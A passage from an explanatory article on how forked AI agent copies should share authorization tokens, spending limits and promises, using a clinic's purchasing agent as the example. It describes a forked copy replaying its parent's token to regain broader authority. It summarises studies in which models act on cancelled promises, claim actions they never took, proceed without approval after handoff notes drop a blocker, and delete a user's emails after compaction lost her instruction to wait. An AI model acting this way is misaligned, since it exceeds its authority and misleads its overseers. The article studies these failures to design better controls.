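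After a fork, this works only if B never had s₀. If the original macaroon was in the memory or conversation that the fork copied, B can use it and ignore the restricted one.

Whoever checks a macaroon also needs K, and could use it to create new ones. This is fine when one service both issues and checks macaroons, but the clinic wouldn't want every supplier to be able to make valid tokens. Madden (2024) lists other drawbacks, including the lack of a standard.

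Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to make tokens. Biscuit's conditions are small logic programs, so a service needs software to run them. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) says that people commonly use Biscuits as bearer tokens, in which case anyone who copies B's token can use it.

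### Six rules for a child token

Niyikiza's own proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. An authorization server issues a root token, from which the holder can make a child token offline. The child's holder can make another, and so on. Every token names its holder's public key, and the holder keeps the private key. To use a tool, an agent presents the whole chain of tokens with its request. The service needs only the authorization server's public key to check the chain, and must refuse the request if any of six rules, or invariants, fails:

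1. Right to delegate: the holder of the parent token must have signed the child.
2. Depth: a child is exactly one level below its parent and no deeper than the parent allows. A child can lower the maximum depth for its own descendants but can't raise it.
3. Lifetime: a child can't expire later than its parent.
4. Capability: a child may allow only tools that its parent allows, with limits at least as strict. If C(T) is the set of tool calls that token T permits, then C(child) ⊆ C(parent).
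5. Cryptographic link: a child contains a hash of its parent, a short code computed from the parent's exact contents.
6. Proof of possession: whoever presents the chain must sign the request with the private key that belongs to the last token.

The need for a cryptographic link is the least obvious. Suppose A has one token for routine supplies and another for a vaccination campaign, and both allow orders from supplier S. A issues B a child of the routine token. Without a hash linking the child to its parent, B could present its token as a child of the campaign token, and every other check might pass. B's order would then appear to belong to the campaign.

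Niyikiza considers the capability rule the only really new part, since the others rely on well-tested cryptography. Adding a caveat to a macaroon can only narrow it, because every caveat has to hold. In Niyikiza's format, each child token lists its own permissions, and the service has to compare them with the parent's. This makes the child's permissions easier to read, but an error in the comparison could let through a token broader than its parent. An automated search for such errors found none in cases with up to eight limits and eight values, and verification was still in progress in June 2026.

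### A token for copy B

Suppose A issues B a token for routine orders, which don't need the clinic's approval. A keeps the single-use approval, which someone has to check separately because the draft leaves approvals to later extensions.

| | A's token | B's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Authorization server | A |
| Holder's key | A's | B's, newly made |
| Level, and deepest level allowed | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
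| Expires | 6 pm | 3 pm |
| Orders: supplier | S or its rival | S |
| Orders: item | Any | Syringes or dressings |
| Orders: boxes | Any number | At most 10 |
| Orders: total price | At most $3,000 | At most $500 |
| Checking stock | Allowed | Allowed |
| Emailing suppliers | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Link to parent | None | Hash of A's token |

At 1 pm, B asks the ordering service for 8 boxes of syringes from S at $5 each. It presents both tokens and signs a statement of the tool, the exact order and the time. The service verifies A's token with the authorization server's public key, then B's token with the key named in A's. It confirms that B's token is correctly derived from A's, hasn't expired and grants no more authority than A's. The order is within every limit and B's signature matches it, so the service accepts it.

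Later B makes the same kind of mistake the old agent made with the gloves, and orders 80 boxes instead of 8. The $400 price is within B's limit, but the number of boxes isn't, so the service refuses the order. It would also refuse if hidden instructions in a supplier's catalogue had misled B. An order with an unlisted option, such as express delivery, would fail too, because once a token limits any detail of a tool call, the call must contain exactly the details the token names.

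This protection works only if someone thought to set the right limit. With only the $500 limit, the order for 80 boxes would have gone through. The ordering service must also make sure that S charges the price B stated, because the token restricts only the number in the request.

B can make a still narrower token for a subagent, such as one that lets it check stock for the next ten minutes and do nothing else. That token would be at level 2, so the subagent couldn't pass its access on. Niyikiza recommends that the last token in a chain last about as long as a single tool call. If a clinic sets the maximum depth very low, however, some agents won't be able to make narrower tokens, and Niyikiza warns that they may end up sharing broad ones.

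### Why a fork needs new keys

Tokens often pass through a model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other programs can read them. Proof of possession makes a token useless to anyone who has only read it. But this protection requires each holder to have a private key that nobody else has, and a fork can break that condition. If A's private key was in a file or in memory when someone copied the whole virtual machine, B has it too. B can then sign requests as A, and the service can't distinguish them from A's own. Keeping the key in a vault doesn't prevent this if the vault signs for either copy without checking which one sent the request.

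Giving B an additional key doesn't fix this. When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) objected that making a child token leaves the parent valid, and asked what would stop an agent further down the chain from replaying the parent. B has a copy of A's token because it must present the whole chain. Normally B can't use that token without A's private key. But after a fork that copied the key, B can present A's token without the child token and regain the $3,000 limit and the permission to email suppliers.

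The clinic should therefore replace A's key as well, or keep the keys where a fork can't copy them. For example, the program that forks the agent could hold the root token and never show its private key to any agent. After a fork, the program would give each copy a new token that names a new key, and cancel the old agent's token or let it expire. This also lets the clinic reduce A's permissions, whereas making B a child of A leaves A's permissions unchanged.

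In Sweeney's design, every agent makes its own pair of keys when it starts, and preferably again for each session. That works for a new subagent, but a copy restored from a snapshot has already started, so it will keep the old keys unless something triggers its program to replace them. Before making new keys, the program should get fresh randomness, or two copies of one snapshot might generate the same key.

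Niyikiza's draft allows a child token to have exactly the same permissions as its parent but a different key, though this uses up one level of delegation depth. When a fork's copies should have equal access, giving each copy its own child token is much better than having them share one token.

### Why narrower tokens don't limit the total

Suppose the clinic tried to express its single-use approval as a $3,000 limit in each copy's token. A and B could each place a $3,000 order, spending $6,000 in total, and both orders would pass every check. One copy could also place the same order twice, because the limit applies to each order and the token doesn't record how many have been placed. Even B's $500 limit would let it spend all of the clinic's remaining $6,000 in 12 orders.

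The capability rule compares each child with its parent and never with the parent's other children. If a parent may spend b and its children may spend b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, the rule ensures that

bᵢ ≤ b for each child,

but the clinic needs

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b.

Nobody can check the sum by looking at B's token alone. Limiting depth doesn't help, because A can create any number of children at the same level. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a draft similar to Niyikiza's, leaves it to whoever issues the tokens to limit the number of children.

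Others working on OAuth have noticed the gap. Song (2026) points out that when a server authorises each subagent separately, no single point limits what the group can do in total. Song suggests, among other remedies, that a leading agent request tokens for the whole group before work starts. The server could then add up the permissions, though a copy forked midway through the job would need separate treatment. Knowles (2026), in *Comment on OAuth WG Recharter*, lists "exhaustible authority" among the primitives OAuth lacks.

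Sweeney's tokens can include a maximum number of calls, and a server that handles every call can count them. But Sweeney only requires the server to compare each child with its parent. A parent limited to ten calls could have three children limited to nine each, or 27 in all, unless the server also counts the children's calls toward the parent's limit.

A shared counter, like the single balance described earlier, limits the copies' total spending if the ordering service checks it and subtracts the price in one step. Otherwise, if $3,000 is left and two copies each order $2,000 worth of supplies at the same moment, both orders could be approved before either price is subtracted.

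If the clinic instead reserves $2,000 for B, as before, somebody still has to count each copy's spending, but the two counts can be kept in different places and neither copy has to wait for the other. If B forks again, its copies must divide the $2,000. A split fails if B can spend its share at two services that count separately, because each service would allow the full $2,000. For an agent that buys from many suppliers, a single counter at the clinic is simpler and safer.

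### Cancelling one token or a whole tree

A service that can check tokens offline keeps working when the authorization server is slow or unreachable. This helps agents that make many calls in quick succession or work across several organisations. The drawback is that an offline check doesn't show whether a token has since been cancelled. Niyikiza's draft has no way to cancel tokens and relies on short lifetimes. Asor adds a status list, which services download periodically to see which tokens have been cancelled. A service may still accept a cancelled token until its next download.

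Sweeney instead routes every request through a delegation server. Like Anthropic's proxy and vault, the server keeps the real credentials and makes each call itself after checking the token B presents. When the clinic cancels a token, the server must stop accepting it within one second and all its descendants within five. These times are requirements in a draft, and Sweeney gives no measurements.

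Suppose B's token is a child of A's, as in the table above, and the clinic decides at 2 pm to cancel A's.

| Design | A loses access | B loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza's draft alone | 6 pm, when its token expires | 3 pm, when its token expires |
| Asor's draft with a status list | When the service next downloads the list | At the same time, if the service also rejects descendants |
| Sweeney's delegation server | Within 1 second | Within 5 seconds |

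If only A is misbehaving, the clinic may want to cancel A's token and leave B running. It can do this if both tokens are children of a root token held by the program that forked the agents. Cancelling the root would then stop both copies. The token hierarchy doesn't have to match the history of the agents, and the clinic should arrange it according to which agents it might need to shut off together.

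A delegation server can also keep the shared counter, since it handles every order. But if it fails, neither copy can work, and an attacker who breaks into it may be able to access all the credentials it stores. Asor considers the online and offline approaches "halves of one design". A disconnected service can use the signed chain to work out information that a server in the middle would already have.

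Offline checking loses most of its advantage for purchases. Someone who captured B's signed order could resend it for about a minute before the signature expired. For any action that can't be undone, Niyikiza requires the service to record which signed requests it has already accepted. This stops replays, but B could still sign a second order for the same goods. The clinic also has to check the balance before each order, so it might as well use an online server for orders and keep offline checks for harmless calls such as looking up stock levels.

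### What is a standard and what is a draft

As of early December 2026, token exchange is a published IETF specification, and the newer proposals for agents are Internet-Drafts. A draft's author can change anything in it, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. It was last revised on 15 June and expires on 17 December. Sweeney's, also an individual submission, expires on 29 January 2027. Asor's expires on 7 March 2027, and Asor intends it to converge with Niyikiza's.

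One proposal that has gone further, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how to apply existing standards to agents. The IETF's working group on the identity of running software adopted the draft, and by September a working-group version had replaced it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which may still change a great deal.

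The team that wrote that draft doubts that agents need new kinds of token. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by one of the team, argues that the field has plenty of standards but an "assembly gap" in putting them together. Niyikiza replies, in effect, that no existing OAuth standard lets a holder make a narrower token that any service can check offline. Niyikiza seems to be right, but this matters mainly to organisations that need offline checks, and the clinic can manage without them.

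The IETF's OAuth group took up the subject in June 2026. Its new charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), includes authorization for automated agents that act on behalf of users, but its December milestones don't include a format for attenuating tokens. At a meeting on 1 June, George Fletcher asked how the group should choose among the proposals, since there were too many for one person to read (*Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose subjects include agent security and identity.

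The clinic can already do most of what it needs with published specifications. Its authorization server can use token exchange to give each copy a short-lived token that identifies it as the actor. Another OAuth specification, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, can tie each token to the copy's own key. The clinic's accounting system would still have to keep track of the $6,000.

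## Deciding which copy must keep a promise

Tokens and a shared balance can stop copies A and B from overspending, but they don't ensure that supplier S gets its answer by Friday at 5 pm. Before noon, one agent owed S that answer, but now two agents have a record of the promise, so the clinic needs a rule for which of them must act on it. The right rule depends on what the agent promised. One copy can answer S on behalf of both, but a promise to keep a secret requires both copies to keep it.

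### What a commitment consists of

Computer scientists who study groups of interacting programs had a theory of promises long before anyone built agents from language models. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as

C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, and p is the condition the debtor must bring about for the creditor. G is the context, a group that includes both parties and whose norms settle their disputes. In the clinic's case, x is the agent, y is S, and p is "S has an answer by Friday at 5 pm". Later work often adds a trigger. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, the debtor must bring about one condition if another holds. For example, a merchant might owe a customer the goods if the customer accepts a quote.

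Singh lists six operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into force | Usually the debtor, by promising |
| Discharge | The condition comes true, which ends the commitment | Usually the debtor, by acting |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the group's policies allow it |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to perform | The creditor or the context |
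| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context |

Forking an agent differs from all of these because it leaves the commitment unchanged but makes the debtor's name ambiguous. The name used to refer to one agent, and it could now mean A, B or the two together. The fork didn't create a commitment, because nobody promised S a second answer, and it didn't delegate one, because nobody passed the debt to B.

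In Singh's account, a commitment doesn't depend on what anyone remembers. Someone who mails a student a job offer is committed as soon as the letter is in the post. The clinic therefore couldn't escape the promise to S by forking its agent from before the promise and shutting down the original. Singh also allows a group to be a debtor, and a named group keeps its identity when its members change, so the clinic could treat "the purchasing agents" as one debtor, however many copies there are.

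### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that only A owes the answer, because A kept the old identifier. S can then find the agent that owes it an answer without knowing about the fork. But which copy keeps the identifier is an administrative detail. If A crashes on Friday morning, B owes S nothing, even though B knows everything it needs to reply. The rule also makes it easy to escape an unwelcome promise by forking the agent, stopping A and continuing with B.

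Alternatively, every copy could owe the answer until one of them gives it. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market with a rule of this kind. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning programs handled 64 route-planning tasks for eight customers, with four computing slots to share. Gurney ran the same scenario under three sets of rules:

- Each copy was a new, independent supplier.
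- The original provider licensed out the copied skill and collected the payment, while a temporary program with no account of its own did each task.
- Each copy was a successor that inherited the original's standing commitment but not its money. Each task created one duty for original and copy together. Whichever did the task got paid, and that ended the duty for both.

The programs found the same routes and finished at the same times in all three runs. The clinic therefore can't tell from its agents' behavior who owes S an answer, and has to choose a rule. Gurney's simulation shows that a shared duty can work in theory, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody performs the duty, because every task succeeded.

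A third possibility is that the clinic made the promise, through its agent, and can choose which copy keeps it. This fits well with Promise Theory, a framework for modelling cooperation between independent agents. Its basic principle, according to Burgess (2026) in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) infers that when one agent helps another to keep a promise, the promise still comes from the agent being helped, and the recipient may not know about the helper. If the clinic made the promise, A and B are both helpers, and replacing one with the other changes nothing for S. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whose intentions an artificial agent carries when it acts for someone else. An agent that buys supplies on the clinic's instructions, with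 the clinic's money, is surely carrying the clinic's intentions.

The same principle makes it harder to argue that B inherits promises automatically. If the old agent promised only its own behaviour, the promise binds B only if B counts as the old agent, which depends on one's theory of identity.

Finally, the clinic could require the creditor's consent, so that B takes over a promise only if S agrees. In Singh's account, the new debtor or the context can delegate a commitment without asking the creditor. Suppliers often care who owes them something, which is a reason to require consent. But an agent with fifty open promises might need fifty replies before it could hand over its work, and the clinic would need a default for creditors who don't reply.

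### The rules applied to four promises

Suppose the agent has also promised S to buy syringes only from S until the end of the year and to read S's complaint about late payments itself instead of passing it on.

| Rule | Answer S by Friday | Keep the rival's quote secret | Buy syringes only from S | Read the complaint itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A owes it | Works unless A stops | Fails, because B may tell S | Fails, because B may buy elsewhere | Works if A is the copy S wants |
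| Every copy owes it until one performs | S probably gets an answer, perhaps two | Works | Binds the copies but not the clinic's staff | Either copy may read it |
| The clinic owes it and names a copy | Works if there is a backup | Works only if the clinic instructs every copy | Works, and binds the staff too | The clinic chooses, whatever S prefers |
| The creditor must agree to a successor | Works if S replies in time | Fails, because B has already read the quote | Fails if B is free until S agrees | Works, because S can choose |

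The answer and the secret differ in a simple way. S gets its answer if at least one copy sends it, but the quote stays secret only if every copy keeps it secret. If each of n copies fails with probability f, independently of the others, then

P(S gets no answer) = fⁿ

P(the secret gets out) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 10% for both promises, forking the agent once reduces the chance of no answer from 10% to 1% and raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 19%. The second copy probably helps less than this, because A and B share a model and a history and may well make the same mistakes. Unless the copies check a shared record first, there is also an 81% chance that both answer.

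No single act by one copy can complete a promise of secrecy, so if every copy owes the promise until one performs it, all of them remain bound until the secret expires or the rival releases them. Requiring the rival's consent after the fork makes little sense, because if the rival refused to accept B as a successor, B would still know the price and would apparently be free to reveal it. It makes more sense to ask before the fork, when the clinic can still leave the quote out of B's history. If the clinic itself owes the promise, it can't just name one copy to keep the secret. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, terms agreed between two organisations have to reach each of the agents involved.

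The exclusive deal is also a restraint, but who the debtor is matters more here. A nurse who orders syringes from the rival breaks the promise if the clinic is the debtor, but not if only the agents are. S surely understood the deal to rule out such orders. The clinic can enforce part of the deal through tokens. In the earlier example, B's token already limits it to S, but A's also allows orders from the rival and would have to exclude syringes from them. If the agent had also promised to buy 100 boxes by December, A and B would owe 100 boxes between them, not 100 each.

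How to keep the promise of personal attention depends on why S asked for it. If S wanted a reader who knows the account, either copy will do at noon, since both know the same things, but a month later only the copy that kept dealing with S may be suitable. If S wanted a single point of contact, the clinic should pick one copy and stick with it. The clinic can tell S about the fork and ask what it wants, which makes the creditor's consent more useful here than for the other three promises.

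None of the rules works for all four promises, but the clinic can combine them. It should treat itself as the debtor, so that no fork can make a promise disappear, and apply every restraint to every copy. For each promised act, it should name one copy to do it and a backup. It needs to ask the creditor only when the promise was personal. A is the obvious choice to answer S, because B's token doesn't let it email suppliers. If A hasn't replied by, say, 3 pm on Friday, the clinic's system can alert a staff member.

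### Who can call off a promise

S might decide on Thursday that it no longer needs an answer. Under Singh's account, S can release the debtor, but A can't release B.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models follow this rule. In a simulated office chat, someone asks an assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. In most episodes, someone then tries to cancel the request. This might be the requester, a person the requester has named to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. The researchers ran six models through 1,440 scripted episodes, varying who cancelled, how they phrased it and how long the assistant had to wait. In half the episodes, the instructions stated that only the requester or someone they named could cancel.

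The researchers wrote the assistant's promise in advance, so each model had to deal with a promise in its history that it hadn't generated, much as B does.

Smaller models often acted on promises after the requester had cancelled them. Without the stated rule, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs in which the requester cancelled directly. It acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. When an ordinary colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Stating the rule largely fixed this in the larger models, which began checking with the requester, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on cancelled promises.

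If A tells B that S has withdrawn its request, B should treat this as a report and check with S. Without the stated rule, the models in the study checked second-hand reports with the requester in only 1% to 44% of runs, depending on the model. With the rule, they checked in 49% to 100% of runs.

Wei and colleagues also gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise, whom they owed it to and whether it was still open. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B acted on released promises in 6% of runs instead of 67%. But without the rule, the models recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel in 42% to 85% of runs. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of episodes correctly with the rule alone and 83% with both the rule and the ledger. Adding the ledger to the rule improved the other four models by 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be chance.

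The clinic's copies should share such a ledger, because S may send its release only to A. The ledger needs to record releases as well as who requested each promise. The researchers also showed models a list that named the requester but didn't record the release. Three of the four models most prone to acting on released promises then did so more often, because the list still described the promise as open. The study used one assistant at a time, so we don't know how well two copies would maintain a shared ledger.

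### Promises a copy cannot keep

A fork can leave a promise with a copy that can't keep it. Even if B remembers the deadline, it can't answer S without permission to email suppliers.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent promises something its software can't do. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind a user tomorrow even though it runs only when the user writes to it. The researchers sent 293 requests for later action to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They tested each model in five setups: with no tools, with basic tools such as a calculator, and with the basic tools plus one of a scheduler, a memory or a way to refer requests to staff.

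With no tools and no information about when they would run, the small models failed in 45.9% of responses. They promised something impossible in 37.2% and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined or told users how to do the job themselves. Tang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to label the responses, including its own, and human checks showed that it reported too many failures. After a generous correction, the small models' failure rate was still at least 31.5%.

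Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models:

| Remedy | Change in failures with no tools | Change in failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the model runs and what it can do | −20.9 points | About 0 | +1.9 points |
| Instruct it to schedule the action or decline | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

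Of the remedies, checking replies worked best, but none reliably made models use a scheduler they already had. So even a capable copy may promise to write on Friday without setting a reminder.

Whether an agent can keep a promise depends on its tools and on when it runs, so a program can check this before the agent acts. The old agent could have kept its promise to S when it made it, but assigning that promise to B would leave it with an agent that can't keep it. The program that forks the agent could check each open promise against each copy's tools and permissions, and report any that neither copy can keep.

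### Finishing what another agent started

If A stops partway through a job, B may have to finish it. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pay an invoice and send the receipt. One model pays the invoice and then hands over to another, which must send the receipt without paying again or choosing a different invoice.

In their method, before the successor proposes anything, a program records which choices and actions are fixed and which obligations are still open, so the successor can't drop an obligation by leaving it out of its plan. The successor then submits a plan for all the remaining work. A checker rejects the plan if it repeats a completed action or leaves out an open obligation. If the plan passes, the successor can carry it out, but an obligation counts as met only when the real system returns evidence, such as confirmation that the receipt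 arrived.

Deng and colleagues tested this on five sets of tasks. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini started each task, and GPT-5.5 took over where needed. When the successor simply carried on, the average success rate was 58.9% and the runs cost $68.82. Adding the record of fixed and open items raised the success rate to 62.1%. The full method reached 70.8% and cost $38.80, partly because the checks stopped bad plans early.

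The method depends on a complete record. In an audit, the program found 62 of the 68 changes that the agents still had to make. It missed the other six, which users had only implied, and in two of those cases the agent reported success with the work unfinished. A promise can also be lost from the record when an agent summarizes its history. In either case, the checker has no basis for rejecting a plan that omits the promise.

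The clinic could make a similar record at noon, listing the order for 40 boxes of gloves as fixed and the answer to S and the return of 36 boxes as open. Deng and colleagues assume that the successor replaces the first agent, so it takes on everything still open. After a fork, both copies keep running, so the record also needs to show which copy has each job. Otherwise A and B could each submit a complete plan, pass the check and arrange the same return.

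### When someone owes the agent

A fork also makes it unclear who the creditor is. Suppose S had promised the old agent $50 off its next order. If both copies ask for the discount, S should give it only once, because the agent was buying for the clinic, which is the creditor.

The answer is less obvious when the promise is made to the AI itself. Some researchers want AI companies to be able to make deals with their models, for example by paying a model to reveal that its goals conflict with the company's. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is a sample policy under which a company would commit not to lie to its models in specially marked messages, with narrow exceptions. The company would also say that it intends to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping it, but wouldn't firmly commit to this yet.

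Forethought's draft leaves open whether the individual is the trained model, one running instance with its prompt, or a larger system of many instances, so it doesn't settle whether each copy collects what is owed. Arbel and colleagues list ease of copying as one reason AIs are hard to count.

Suppose a company promises an agent $1,000 worth of computing time, and ten copies of the agent exist when payment is due. If each copy collects in full, the company owes $10,000, and an agent that can fork itself can increase its reward. If only the copy with the old identifier collects, the company can avoid paying by shutting that copy down. If the copies share the payment, each gets $100, and every further fork reduces each copy's share.

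A fund avoids some of these problems. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the company pays a foundation, which sets the money aside for the interests of the AI that made the deal. The AI and the foundation's trustees decide how to spend it. In a scenario in *notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, a company promises 10% of its equity for possible payments to AIs. Copying an agent doesn't enlarge either fund, so a fund is the best of the options for a payment agreed before a fork. The trustees would still have to decide what to do if the copies wanted different things.

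Compensation for harm should depend on when the harm happened. If it happened before the fork, it happened only once, like the order for 40 boxes of gloves, even though every copy has a record of it. If the company harms two copies separately after the fork, each has its own claim. Other promises don't involve scarce resources. A company that has promised to be honest with an agent can and should be honest with all ten copies.

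Forethought's draft would have the company save the weights of its deployed models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. For experiments that deceive a model, the company would also save the prompts and context, so that it could later compensate the model as it was when it made its decision. But restarting the model from that state would create another copy. If the company compensated only the restarted copy, any copies that had been running since the experiment would get nothing.

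Deals can bind copies as well as benefit them. In *Being honest with AIs*, the Redwood Research proposal behind Forethought's draft, Lukas Finnveden wants companies to be able to tell an AI that one of its copies accepted payment in return for help from all of them, and to ask it to follow through. The company pays once, but every copy has to do its part, as with the rival's quote. Finnveden doubts that an AI would necessarily be happy to be represented by another with the same weights but a very different prompt. Such copies share their training but not their history, so most of them never saw the offer. An agent forked after the deal has the offer and its acceptance in context, which strengthens both the company's case for holding it to the deal and the agent's claim to benefit from it.

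## Passing on obligations without losing them

Unlike copy B, a subagent or a fresh agent that takes over the work knows about the promise to supplier S only if somebody put it in a note. Advice on writing such notes tends to focus on the task. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the answer, the success criteria and when to stop. A note could include all of these and still omit that S expects an answer on Friday.

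Obligations can also get lost when a subagent reports back to the main agent. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code returns only a summary and a little metadata. If the subagent promised S a delivery date, the main agent would learn of the promise only if the summary included it.

The simplest way to lose an obligation is to leave it out of the note. A writer can also mention it but weaken the requirement, so that "don't order until the clinic approves" becomes "approval is still being sorted out", or leave out who is responsible, as in "someone should get back to S". When agents write each note from the previous one, every rewrite can introduce these mistakes, and later writers can't restore what was dropped.

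### Requirements that turn into advice

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a blocker, a condition that someone must meet before an agent may act. In one invented office task, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved sharing it. One model, given all the information, identifies the missing approval, a second writes a handoff note, and a third chooses an action from the note without seeing the policy behind it. In one example, the note called the approval "a formality", and the third model asked to send the summary.

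The first model identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later failure came from the note or its reader. The researchers counted a blocker as deactivated if the note no longer made the action wait for the condition.

| How the second model wrote the note | Blockers deactivated | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the blocker in full (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to resolve ("ownership deferral") | 76.7% | 60.8% |
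| Fitted the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Summarised over several stages ("multihop compression") | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged more notes than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. Perhaps readers are cautious when a note is vague, but take it as permission to go ahead when it leaves the approval to someone later.

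These results are evidence about which parts of a note matter, but the percentages don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail. The researchers asked for each kind of note, simulated the stages of compression within one model response, and had the third model treat the note as authoritative and proceed despite a mere caveat. The models also differed greatly. Across all the conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while one configuration of DS-V4-Pro did in 58.3% of runs.

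To test that, Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and restored four things: an explicit stop, the condition to meet, who could meet it, and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop reduced them from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%, so a model can go ahead without approval even when its notes show that approval is missing.

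Instructing the third model to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, with the notes unchanged. But this protects only the agent that gets the instruction, so the next agent to read the note has the same problem.

### Facts that arrive without their conditions

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, tested how well models' summaries keep a fact, such as the rival's price, together with the condition on sharing it. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios, each with facts that a later agent needed and conditions on sharing sensitive details. A judge model scored how much of each the summaries kept, from 0 to 1. Under a 25-word limit, GPT-5-mini's score for conditions fell from 0.954 to 0.690, while its score for facts stayed above 0.99. Two other models' scores for conditions fell to 0.580 and 0.557. The three models completely omitted between 25% and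 39% of the conditions but none of the facts.

The researchers then gave models a sensitive fact and varied only the wording of the condition. They counted how many of 48 outputs revealed the fact to the wrong audience, including by paraphrase:

| Condition in the note | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 10 | 6 |
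| It is confidential | 8 | 3 |
| Do not disclose it | 2 | 1 |

Asking politely worked much better than asking for discretion, probably because the polite request at least specifies what not to do.

A typed field, which has a fixed meaning that a program can check, worked even better. When each fact came with a list of permitted audiences, neither model leaked it in 48 outputs, based on a count of exact phrases and known aliases. When the lists were deliberately reversed, one model leaked 44 times and the other 38. The researchers supplied the correct lists, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would fill in the field correctly.

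In one control, a single agent read the whole conversation, including the conditions, as copy B would. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs, compared with 2 when it worked from a note that stated the condition explicitly. Having the full history doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep information private, and a good note can be safer. A stronger model with the full conversation leaked only once in 48 outputs, so the risk depends heavily on which model the clinic uses.

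### Notes written from other notes

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost when agents pass notes along a chain. The study used 56 small games with hidden rules, each simple enough to explain in 300 characters. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. All six models did worse in the chain. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 4.41 points out of 5 in the later rounds with its memory intact, and 3.77 in the chain.

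On the ten games where Sol lost most, summarising summaries caused most of the loss. Sol scored 4.24 with its own memory and 4.29 when each new agent got the complete record of earlier rounds. It scored 3.47 when the new agent got a short note written from that record, and 1.65 when the note's writer had seen only the previous note and one round.

The arrangement that passed on the complete record is the closest to a fork, although it left out the earlier agents' reasoning. Its results suggest that a new agent can use another agent's history as well as it uses its own. Agents that hand over notes instead should write each note from the original record.

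Promises should be easier to pass on than the rules Liu studied, because promises are stated in words, while Liu's agents had to work the rules out. But an agent that loses a rule can rediscover it by playing, whereas an agent that loses a promise to S can't recover it by comparing prices. Sol's notes kept 89% of correct facts from one note to the next. If promises survived at that rate and nobody restored the missing ones, about 56% would be left after five rewrites.

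### Forks lose obligations when their context fills up

A forked copy has the whole conversation only until the conversation outgrows the model's context. Most systems then replace the older text with a summary, which leaves the copy in much the same position as an agent that received a note.

Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post quoted by Simon Willison. The agent kept deleting emails while she told it to stop.

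Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the model deleted nothing without permission before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. In wider tests with invented instructions, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average, and generally kept fewer as the conversation grew longer. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints people had written in real software requests.

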